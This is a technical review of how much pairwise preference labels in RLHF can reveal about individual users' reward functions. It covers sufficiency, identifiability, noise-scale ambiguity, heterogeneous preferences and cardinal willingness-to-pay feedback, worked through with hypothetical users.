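# Statistical limits of preference labels for learning diverse human values in RLHF

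## Preference labels, reward models and people who differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people like. The training data usually consists of preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. A single label does not directly measure how much better the person thought the chosen response was. People also want different things from a language model, and researchers disagree about how much preference labels can reveal about these differences. In particular, they disagree about whether a system can infer a new person's values from only a few of that person's choices.

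### From comparisons to a trained model

Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to improve text summaries. The version that most language-model developers now follow comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration responses written by people, then took three further steps.

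1. **Collect comparisons.** A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. **Train the language model against the reward model.** The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

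The contractors preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which skips the second step. DPO treats the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward and fits them directly to the labels.

### How scores become choices

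Both methods need an assumption about how a person's values turn into choices. Write r(x, y) for the reward function, a numerical score for how much a person values response y to prompt x. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, a person picks the second response with probability

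sigma(reward gap), where sigma(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50 that the person chooses the second response. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Changing the sign of the gap swaps the two responses' probabilities, so a gap of -1 gives 0.27. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the person favours the second response by about 2.7 to 1 at a gap of 1 and about 20 to 1 at a gap of 3. The label z is +1 if the person chose the second response and -1 if they chose the first.

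To fit a reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to that prompt doesn't change how probable the labels are. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by such a shift lead to the same optimal language model, so the ambiguity is harmless for training.

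The Bradley-Terry model can be false because it restricts which preferences a person can have. If someone's reward gap between responses A and B is 1, and the gap between B and C is also 1, then the gap between A and C must be 2, and the person must prefer A to C 88% of the time. No reward function of this kind can describe someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) sets out the conditions under which comparison data fits any Bradley-Terry model. Much of the theory on differing users assumes that the model holds for each person and focuses on the difficulties caused by differences between people.

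### Rewards as weighted features

A reward function could in principle be any rule for scoring text. Theorists usually narrow it to a weighted sum. They describe each response by a list of numbers, its features phi(x, y), and describe each person by a list of weights theta, the user parameter. The reward is

r(x, y) = phi(x, y) · theta,

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

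Suppose there are two features, brevity and detail. The first response is long and thorough, with features (0, 1), and the second is short and bare, with features (1, 0). Subtracting the first response's features from the second's gives the feature difference, d-phi = (1, -1). Ruth likes short answers, and her user parameter is theta = (0.5, -0.5). Her reward gap is 1 × 0.5 + (-1) × (-0.5) = 1, so she picks the short response 73% of the time. If she felt three times as strongly, with theta = (1.5, -1.5), her gap would be 3 and she would pick it 95% of the time.

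Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that with rewards in this form, estimating theta from labels is logistic regression on feature differences, a standard statistical technique. The features in a real reward model are typically the internal numbers that a language model computes as it reads the prompt and response, rather than named qualities such as brevity. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of them. The linear form is therefore less restrictive than it looks, provided that those numbers capture what people care about.

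### One reward model for everyone

Standard RLHF pools everybody's labels and fits one reward function to them. Suppose a second user, Omar, likes detail exactly as much as Ruth likes brevity. His parameter is (-0.5, 0.5), his gap on the same comparison is -1, and he picks the short response 27% of the time. If Ruth and Omar give the same number of labels, the pooled share of votes for the short response is (0.73 + 0.27)/2, or one half. Their preferences cancel on every other comparison too, because sigma(t) and sigma(-t) add up to 1. The best single fit is therefore theta = (0, 0), which describes a person who cares about neither length nor detail, unlike either user. The fit would be the same if both users' preferences were three times as strong.

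Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, describe the general problem that fitting a single Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the resulting score depends on whose labels the developer sampled and on the loss function, so it is not a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem, because removing the separate reward model does not settle whose preferences count.

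The assumption is worse for some groups of people than for others. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for labelers whose data was used in training. But the team of labelers was small, and OpenAI had selected its members with a screening test. The paper describes the result as alignment to "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers.

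The public's preferences are more varied. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two language models. They estimated the average weight users give each feature of a response and how much that weight varies between users. A user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users would rather not have the table. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter responses. These percentages depend on the assumption that tastes follow a bell curve. The estimation also treats each vote as coming from a different person, so day-to-day changes in one user's tastes add to the measured variety.

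In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Arena users, based on that user's votes, and compared those rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They interpret this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most individuals, but sampling error must explain some of the weak correlation. The average user submitted 59 queries and there were 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings based on so few noisy votes would correlate weakly with the overall ranking even if everyone had the same tastes.

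Preferences are called heterogeneous when different people have different reward functions, and Liu and colleagues put this first among the statistical challenges of RLHF. One common fix gives each labeler a reliability score that multiplies the gap in reward between two responses. A careless labeler gets a low score, so the model treats their choices as close to coin flips. This helps when labelers share values and differ only in attention, but not when two equally careful labelers want opposite things, because a positive multiplier can't change which response has the higher reward. Newer models therefore give each person or group separate weights. The data have begun to change too. The PRISM dataset includes feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with information about who they are, so that researchers can study the variation directly.

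Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop optimizing for the average user. If 60% of labelers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled labels will consistently give the 40% the style they like less. Someone in the minority on tone, length and formality will get the less suitable option on all three. Gârbacea considers several objections, including the cost of serving billions of users individually, the loss of common standards for outside audits, and the risk that detailed user profiles could be used for manipulation. In response, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style and format vary by user but factual accuracy and safety rules do not.

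That answer addresses the ethical objections better than the statistical one. Gârbacea treats the shortage of data about each user as a design problem with workable solutions, such as learning from a few examples and choosing questions well. Whether design can solve the problem depends on what can be learned from a person's labels. The potential gain is considerable. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a system that picked among ten models' responses using the prompt and the average user's tastes beat the best single model 54% of the time. A system that also used the individual's tastes beat the same model 65% of the time, but it was given those tastes exactly, and a real system would have to learn them.

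### Three targets

Tailoring responses to one person, choosing a default for everyone, and measuring disagreement within a population require estimates of different quantities.

Tailoring a system to one person requires that person's reward function, or their theta in the linear form. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) pursue this target in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They want a system to predict a user's choices from a handful of that user's labels, when the user contributed nothing to its training.

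The natural quantity for a default is the average reward of the population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) takes this as its target and calls it utilitarian. Averaging assumes that a point of reward means the same for everyone, an assumption the other jobs don't need.

The remaining quantity is the spread of rewards across people. In a town with equal numbers of Ruths and Omars, the average reward gap between the short and the long response is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. In a town where nobody cares about length, both are 0. The best default is the same in both towns, but personalisation would help only in the first.

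Preference data can be enough to estimate one quantity but not another. Fradkin and colleagues estimate the average and spread of tastes among Arena users without learning any particular user's tastes. Even the average can be impossible to estimate when each person gives only one label, because the pooled votes may favour the response with the lower average reward.

### Four questions about labels

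When a system trained on preference labels fails to pick up what someone wants, the cause may lie in any of four places.

- **Do the labels determine the answer?** Imagine unlimited labels from Ruth, on every kind of comparison. If only one theta fits them all, her theta is identifiable. If two different parameters predict exactly the same choices, no amount of ingenuity will separate them.
- **Does a summary keep it?** Systems often compress a person's labels before using them. One that stored only how often Ruth chose the second response, and forgot what the responses were like, would have thrown away her taste for brevity. A summary that loses nothing relevant to the unknown parameter, under a stated model, is a sufficient statistic.
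- **Can the learner read it?** Suppose a summary happened to equal the cube of a user's weight. Taking the cube root would recover the weight exactly. A learner that could only multiply the summary by a fixed number would get most users wrong, although the information was there all along.
- **Are there enough labels?** Ruth picks the short response 73% of the time, so in a run of three such comparisons there is an 18% chance that most of her votes go to the long one. Three is a realistic number. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each.

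Sun and colleagues claim that a system given only binary labels cannot adapt to unseen users, "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data" (a transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models). Unlimited data rules out a shortage of labels as the cause, but the fault could still lie in the labels themselves, the summary or the learner. Developers would have to collect another kind of feedback if the labels are at fault, but could keep the labels and change the software if the fault is in the summary or the learner.

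## What one person's choices determine

Suppose Ruth labelled comparisons forever, her tastes never changed, and the Bradley-Terry model described her choices exactly. No developer will have such data, but this ideal case shows which problems more labels would fix and which would remain. With exact definitions of sufficiency and identifiability, we can work out what a system could learn about her.

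### Sufficiency and identifiability

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, called a summary of a sample sufficient when nothing else computed from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter. The usual test is factorisation. A summary T is sufficient for theta exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

P(data; theta) = g(T, theta) × h(data),

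where h does not involve theta. Take a coin that lands heads with probability p. A particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability p^k (1 - p)^(n - k). The sequence enters this formula only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient for p. Anyone who knows k would learn nothing more about the coin's bias from the order of the tosses.

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data could reveal. According to *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020), statisticians roughly agree that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give the data different probability distributions. The coin's bias, p, is identifiable because it equals the long-run share of heads.

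Now suppose that two mints both make coins of every possible bias, and we want to know which mint made this coin. The mint isn't in the formula, so equally biased coins from the two mints behave identically, and no number of tosses can identify the maker. The number of heads is still sufficient for the bias and the mint together, but sufficiency guarantees only that it is as useful as the full record of tosses, which can't identify the mint either.

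A summary can also be insufficient even when the parameter is identifiable. Fisher compared two ways to estimate the spread of a bell curve, one from the average size of the deviations and one from the average of their squares. Both give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but the first wastes information, so a statistician who uses it needs about 14% more observations to reach the same precision. Lewbel (2018) stresses in *The Identification Zoo* that identification comes logically before estimation, since no estimator can converge on a parameter that the data do not identify.

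### A sufficient summary of Ruth's labels

Assume that the features are known and that Ruth's reward is linear in them. Her reward gap on a comparison is then d-phi · theta, and the Bradley-Terry probability of her label z is

P(z) = sigma(z d-phi · theta) = exp(z d-phi · theta / 2) / (2 cosh(d-phi · theta / 2)),

where cosh(t) = (exp(t) + exp(-t))/2. The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom of sigma by the same exponential. Since cosh(t) and cosh(-t) are equal, the label drops out of the denominator.

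If each label is an independent choice, the probability of all n labels is the product of these terms:

P(z_1, ..., z_n) = exp(S · theta / 2) / [product over i of 2 cosh(d-phi_i · theta / 2)],

with S = z_1 d-phi_1 + ... + z_n d-phi_n.

The labels now appear only in S, the sum of label times feature difference, so S is sufficient for theta given the comparisons. S contains one number per feature, however many labels Ruth gives. If she compares the short and long responses 100 times and picks the short one 73 times, S is 73 × (1, -1) - 27 × (1, -1) = (46, -46).

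S determines the best estimate of theta only for a given set of comparisons. Suppose brevity is the only feature. One user answers 100 comparisons in which the second response is 1 unit briefer, and picks the briefer one 70 times, so S = 70 - 30 = 40. Another user answers 100 comparisons in which the second response is 2 units briefer, and picks the briefer one 60 times, so S = 2 × (60 - 40) = 40. S is the same for both, but the best estimate of theta is ln(70/30) = 0.85 for the first user and ln(60/40)/2 = 0.20 for the second. A system that stores S therefore also needs the comparisons it asked, or at least the distribution that generated them.

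Sufficiency also depends on the exact shape of sigma. Many statisticians prefer to model noise in choices with a bell curve, which gives sigma a very similar shape. But the log-odds are then not linear in theta, so the labels no longer combine into a single sum, and S loses some of the information.

### Recovering theta from the label moment

Dividing S by n gives the average of label times feature difference. As the labels accumulate, this average settles at the label moment, mu(theta), the quantity on which Sun and colleagues build their theorem about in-context adaptation. Ruth's average label on one comparison is sigma(gap) - sigma(-gap), which equals tanh(gap/2), an S-shaped curve that runs from -1 to 1. Averaging over comparisons, written E, gives

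mu(theta) = E[tanh(d-phi · theta / 2) d-phi].

Sun and colleagues correctly say that this mapping contains everything about theta that unlimited labels could reveal. They also call it "compressive" and suggest that it may collapse different parameters into "possibly indistinguishable representations". If it did, two people with different values could share a label moment, and even unlimited labels could not distinguish them.

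It does not happen when the comparisons are varied enough. The following proof is a derivation made here from standard facts about logistic regression. The derivative of mu with respect to theta is the matrix

J(theta) = E[(1/2) sech²(d-phi · theta / 2) d-phi d-phi^T],

where sech is 1/cosh and d-phi d-phi^T is the square table of products of the entries of d-phi. For any direction v in the space of weights,

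v^T J(theta) v = E[(1/2) sech²(d-phi · theta / 2) (d-phi · v)²].

The sech² term is always positive and the squared term is never negative, so the average can be zero only if d-phi · v is zero on essentially every comparison. That would mean essentially no comparison varies the features in direction v. If the feature differences span the space, no such direction exists and J(theta) is positive definite.

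Any two different parameters, theta_a and theta_b, have different label moments. Along the straight line from theta_a to theta_b, v · mu changes at the rate v^T J v, where v = theta_b - theta_a. This rate is positive at every point, so v · mu is larger at theta_b than at theta_a. Unlimited labels therefore identify theta.

Two kinds of comparison are enough to recover Ruth's parameter. Half the time she sees the short and the long response, with d-phi = (1, -1). The other half, she sees two equally brief responses, the second more detailed, with d-phi = (0, 1). Her gaps are 1 and -0.5, her average labels are 0.462 and -0.245, and her label moment is (0.231, -0.354). Doubling the label moment gives (0.462, -0.707). The first entry is the average label on the short-long comparison, and the sum of the two entries, -0.245, is the average label on the other. The formula gap = ln((1 + average)/(1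 - average)) then gives the gaps, 1 and -0.5. The second gap is the weight on detail, and the first is the weight on brevity minus the weight on detail, so theta = (0.5, -0.5).

With many features and many kinds of comparison, no such shortcut exists, but the calculation is still routine. The parameter is the unique value of theta that maximizes theta · mu / 2 - E[ln(2 cosh(d-phi · theta / 2))]. Ordinary logistic regression computes this value in the limit of unlimited data.

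Sun and colleagues' first theorem already assumes the spanning condition, in the equivalent form that the matrix E[d-phi d-phi^T] has full rank. Under this condition, the label moments fill a region with as many dimensions as theta, not the "typically low-dimensional manifold" they describe. The mapping is curved, as they say, but it is compressive only in the weaker sense that it brings strong preferences close together. With one feature and d-phi always equal to 1, weights of 1, 3, 6 and 10 give label moments of 0.462, 0.905, 0.995 and 0.9999. The larger weights are therefore hard to distinguish with limited data.

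The proof works for any known curve that rises steadily with the reward gap, including the Bradley-Terry curve and the bell-curve version. So if the shape of the noise changes and the developer knows the new shape, theta stays identifiable even though the sum may no longer be sufficient.

### Shifts and directions that labels leave open

Adding the same constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change Ruth's choices between answers to that prompt, so we can't tell from her labels whether she values a good answer to her tax question more than a good recipe.

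In the linear model, labels also cannot be used to estimate the weight of a feature that describes only the prompt. For example, a feature that records whether the question is about cooking has the same value for both responses, so subtraction removes it from d-phi. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that pairwise data can identify only the directions of the parameter that affect reward differences.

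A set of comparisons can also miss a direction by accident. If Ruth saw only the comparison with d-phi = (1, -1), her labels would determine only that the difference between her two weights is 1. The parameters (0.5, -0.5), (1, 0) and (0, -1) would all fit those labels perfectly. The first describes someone who likes brevity and dislikes detail, the second someone indifferent to detail, and the third someone indifferent to brevity. They would give different predictions for two equally brief responses with different amounts of detail.

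Her reward gap on the familiar comparison is identifiable, although neither weight is. In *identification*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same distribution. They call a function of the parameter identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent parameter values. Her reward gap is 1 for all three candidates.

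Real comparisons usually vary at least slightly along every direction, but the variation along some directions may be very small. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* measures this with a quantity called connectivity. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly the amount of variation along the direction where the comparisons vary least. The paper's upper bound on the error in the learned reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the bound becomes useless as connectivity approaches zero.

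The paper also tested the idea on real data by training linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test set (3.3 and 0.85, in units of 0.0001) and accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A model trained on a third dataset, SHP, had a connectivity of 15.1 and an accuracy of 78.4%, although it learned smaller reward gaps. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was the most accurate, at 82.2%, with a connectivity of 9.0. Four datasets are limited evidence, and the less connected safety dataset did slightly better than the other. Still, the results fit the theory that models learn little from labels about contrasts the labels seldom contain.

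### Strong preferences and steady choices

The Bradley-Terry formula contains an assumption about noise that is easy to overlook. Suppose that the appeal of a response at the moment of choice is its reward plus a random error, and that a number q sets the size of the errors. With the standard error distribution, the person picks the second response with probability

sigma(reward gap / q).

The usual formula sets q = 1. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that binary choices identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

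Two more hypothetical users are Ines and Paul. Ines cares twice as much as Ruth about brevity and detail, and her choices are equally noisy. Paul cares as much as Ruth, but his choices are half as noisy, perhaps because he reads more carefully.

| User | theta | Noise q | Picks the short response over the long one | Picks more detail at equal brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (0.5, -0.5) | 1 | 73% | 38% |
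| Ines | (1, -1) | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Paul | (0.5, -0.5) | 0.5 | 88% | 27% |

Ines and Paul have the same choice probabilities on every possible comparison, so no number of labels can tell them apart. The proof that theta is identifiable still holds, because it assumes everyone's noise is 1. But the labels identify only each person's theta divided by that person's own noise, which is (1, -1) for both.

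This does little harm in a system that serves one person. Ines and Paul would choose alike in future too, so a prediction that suits one suits the other. The scale also matters little when a developer trains a language model for one user. The standard objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, multiplies the penalty for drifting from the starting model by a weight. Doubling both the rewards and that weight gives the same best model, so a developer who mistook Paul's rewards for Ines's could correct for this by adjusting the weight.

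The missing scale does matter when a developer compares people. Suppose one default must serve two users, and one of them is Tomás, who prefers the long response with a gap of -1.5 and a noise of 1. If the other is Ines, whose gap is 2, the average gap is 0.25 and the short response is the better default. If the other is Paul, whose gap is 1, the average is -0.25 and the long response is better. The labels are identical in both cases, so a developer who chooses the default by averaging the fitted rewards will treat Paul as if he were Ines, and so give extra weight to people who choose consistently.

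Assuming that everyone is equally noisy removes the ambiguity only by stipulation. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* models a person as weighing noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold b, then picking the alternative that is better by v with probability sigma(2bv). Doubling the threshold has the same effect on choices as doubling the difference in value, so choices alone can't distinguish someone who deliberates longer from someone who cares more. The paper assumes one threshold for all labelers and notes that this amounts to assuming they are equally noisy. It argues that an average reward makes sense only with some way to measure how strongly people prefer things, and proposes using response time.

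The noise in one person's answers may also vary. If Ruth answers tax questions carefully and recipe questions while watching television, her gaps on the two topics are in different units, and her labels don't show which topic she feels more strongly about. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this with a separate noise scale for each prompt, and prove when outside information could determine that scale.

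Their theorem starts from the scores (gap - margin) / q for several comparisons on one prompt, where each margin is a known amount of reward. The scores determine q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between the numbers for the two responses compared. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C gives these margins, so q stays unknown. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no such numbers exist, and the scores determine q. A single comparison can never determine q, and most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses. People's ratings of how strongly they prefer a response also don't supply the scores. They therefore estimate a relative scale by pooling prompts and don't claim that it equals the true noise.

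### What remains without the Bradley-Terry model

If no reward function generates Ruth's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, there is no theta to identify. Her labels still determine the probability that she picks one response over the other, for every pair she compares often enough. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* calls the collection of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution and treats it as the basic object that comparison data encode, whatever process produced the data.

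A set of scores can represent these probabilities only if each response can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). The score of a response is then the logarithm of its h. The odds around any loop of comparisons must multiply to 1, because each h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time, has odds of about 2.7 at every step. These multiply to about 20, so no set of scores can represent that person's choices.

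According to the paper, the Bradley-Terry model always fits when developers draw the preferred response from one source and the rejected response independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the first source produces it and how often the second does. The paper warns that the model may fail when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent.

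A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway gets the model's closest approximation to the person's choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. For the person with circular preferences, equal numbers of all three comparisons give A, B and C the same score, so the fitted model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Adding more comparisons between A and B would raise A's score above B's, even though the person's preferences had not changed. In an experiment with 131,072 simulated comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was true and 6.6 when it was false. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

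### Why perfectly consistent choices reveal less

A person who always picks the response with the higher reward reveals less about her rewards than one whose choices are noisy. If Ruth always chooses this way, she picks the short response every time, whether her reward gap is 0.1 or 10. Any other rewards that put the responses in the same order would produce the same choices, so her labels identify only the order.

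The linear model recovers somewhat more than the order, because the same parameter governs every comparison. A noiseless label gives the sign of d-phi · theta. Without noise, the two comparisons that determined Ruth's parameter when she was noisy tell a developer only that her weight on brevity exceeds her weight on detail and that her weight on detail is negative. Both conditions hold for the parameter (-0.1, -2), which describes someone who slightly dislikes brevity.

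Finer trade-offs narrow the range. With theta = (0.5, -0.5), Ruth accepts a response that adds 1 unit of brevity and 0.9 of detail, and refuses one that adds 1 unit of brevity and 1.1 of detail. Her weights must therefore be nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. With comparisons in every direction, the labels determine the direction of theta exactly, because any two different directions give some comparison opposite signs. The labels can't determine theta's length, because the label moment has a step from -1 to 1 in place of the smooth tanh curve, so it is the same for theta, 2 theta and 100 theta.

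Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far many kinds of data can determine a reward function. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, however much was collected. The data are good enough for a given use if all the reward functions within each group lead to the same result in that use. They study tasks with many steps, in which people compare sequences of actions called trajectories.

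Noisy comparisons are provably strictly more informative than noiseless ones. If the errors follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, the noise level is known, and people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps against doing nothing, then the labels determine the reward of every step exactly. Even the zero point is fixed, because doing nothing earns zero. If people compare only complete trajectories, the labels leave open an additive constant and any transfer of reward between steps that cancels over the whole trajectory. For example, labels on a language model's complete responses don't show which sentence earned the reward. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and in some tasks they determine little more than the preference order.

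Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are good enough for computing the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the best action also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. For example, knowing the order of the responses isn't enough to tell whether a 50% chance of the best one is worth risking the worst.

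Asking people about such gambles is another way to learn the relative sizes of reward differences. If Ruth is indifferent between getting response B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's reward is halfway between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between gambles determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant and a positive scale factor. This works without any assumption about errors, but it doesn't settle the comparison between Ines and Paul, because each person's scale factor is still undetermined.

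Skalse and colleagues emphasise that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err more often when two responses are close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. If a labeler instead pressed the wrong button 10% of the time whether the gap was 0.1 or 10, unlimited labels would again reveal only the order of the responses.

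## Whether choices show how much someone cares

A preference label is ordinal, meaning it shows which response a person preferred but not how much better they thought it was, which would be cardinal information. Ruth's labels revealed the size of her reward gaps only because she sometimes chose the response she valued less, and did so more often when the gap was small. Whether this inference works for real people depends on four premises.

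1. A person has a reward for each response, and the gap between two rewards measures how much the choice matters to that person.
2. The chance of choosing the less valued response depends only on the gap, and falls as the gap grows.
3. The developer knows the curve that links the gap to that chance.
4. The data contain enough labels to estimate the chance.

If all four hold, a developer can convert choice frequencies into reward gaps. Most datasets contain only one label for each pair of responses, so a reward model must estimate the frequencies from similar comparisons. More labels would solve that problem, but they would not help if the consistency of people's choices depended on something other than how much they care.

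### A spelling error and a medical error

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use two imagined comparisons to challenge the link between how consistently people choose and how much they care. In the first, the two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People would reject the faulty response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat fixing the spelling error as equal in importance to correcting the health advice.

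People may reject the dangerous response slightly more often than the misspelled one, but that difference wouldn't show how much worse the medical error is. Suppose they reject the misspelled response 99% of the time and the dangerous one 99.99% of the time. A developer would need many thousands of labels to detect the difference, and the resulting reward gaps of 4.6 and 9.2 would make the medical error only twice as bad as the spelling error. If it is really 100 times as bad, and its gap is 9.2, then the gap for the spelling error is 0.09 and people should choose the misspelled response 48% of the time. They would obviously choose it far less often, because it has nothing in its favour, however little the spelling error matters.

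### Trade-offs across prompts

Misjudging how much someone cares about a choice affects training because a language model can improve on one prompt while getting worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The main example has three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better responses to the other two, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The table adds a second person, whose preferences produce the same labels.

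| Prompt | Better model | Reward gap, first person | Reward gap, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Model B wins two of the three comparisons for both people, so an algorithm given only the labels must choose the same model for both, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

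Whitfill and Slocum generalise this in a theorem about one person's preferences over whole models. They take that person to be the developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between users. They assume that these preferences satisfy four standard axioms, which together imply that a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of the average reward of its responses. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every possible set of available models.

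The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two people can agree about every pair of responses to the same prompt but weigh the prompts differently, and so prefer different models. Their labels are identical no matter how many the developer collects.

This is compatible with the earlier result that labels identify rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, because the theorem's labels record preferences without error and so provide no choice frequencies to learn from. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two reward functions give the same ranking of models if and only if they differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on every pair leave these same ambiguities, provided the noise is the same on every prompt. A developer who accepts that noise measures strength of preference could therefore use such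 labels to find the best model.

Choices can also show how much someone cares even without noise. The theorem allows the rewards on different prompts to be completely unrelated, but reward models are built on the assumption that similar qualities matter on many prompts. Suppose a spelling error is equally bad everywhere. A developer could show people two medical answers, one with the correct dose and ten spelling errors, and one with the wrong dose and perfect spelling. Anyone who chose the first would reveal that the correct dose matters more to them than ten spelling errors. As with Ruth's noiseless choices, enough of these trade-offs determine the direction of theta, which is all a developer needs to rank models for one person. This works only if the data contains such trade-offs and the qualities keep the same weights from one prompt to the next.

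### Asking people for a price

Whitfill and Slocum prefer to collect cardinal information directly. They asked labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers, undergraduates and freelancers, gave these values for over 25,000 tuples of a prompt and two responses. They reported that naming an amount made each label take about 6 to 10% longer.

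The amounts look sensible in the published examples. One labeler gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. The value for a somewhat more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was 0.13.

To train on this data, they changed DPO to fit the language model's implicit reward gap to the stated amount by minimising the squared difference. They call this cardinal DPO (CDPO). They also prove that, given enough data, RLHF with a reward model fitted to the amounts always finds the most preferred model. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, which means an extra dollar is worth the same however much money a person has.

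This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a dollar usually matters more to a poor labeler than to a rich one, so raw payments would give rich labelers more influence. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of wealth but also removes real differences in how much people care. If Ines cares twice as much as Ruth and they are equally rich, Ines will offer $2 wherever Ruth offers $1, but their values are identical after the division. Whitfill and Slocum's proof shows that one person's rewards can be rescaled, but it doesn't justify rescaling several people's rewards separately before pooling them. The division assumes that everyone cares equally, much as the Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

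The payments were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that people give broadly similar answers whether payments are real or hypothetical. The division would cancel the exaggeration if every labeler exaggerated all their values by the same factor, but not if labelers exaggerated only when a high number sounds responsible, as it might for a safety problem.

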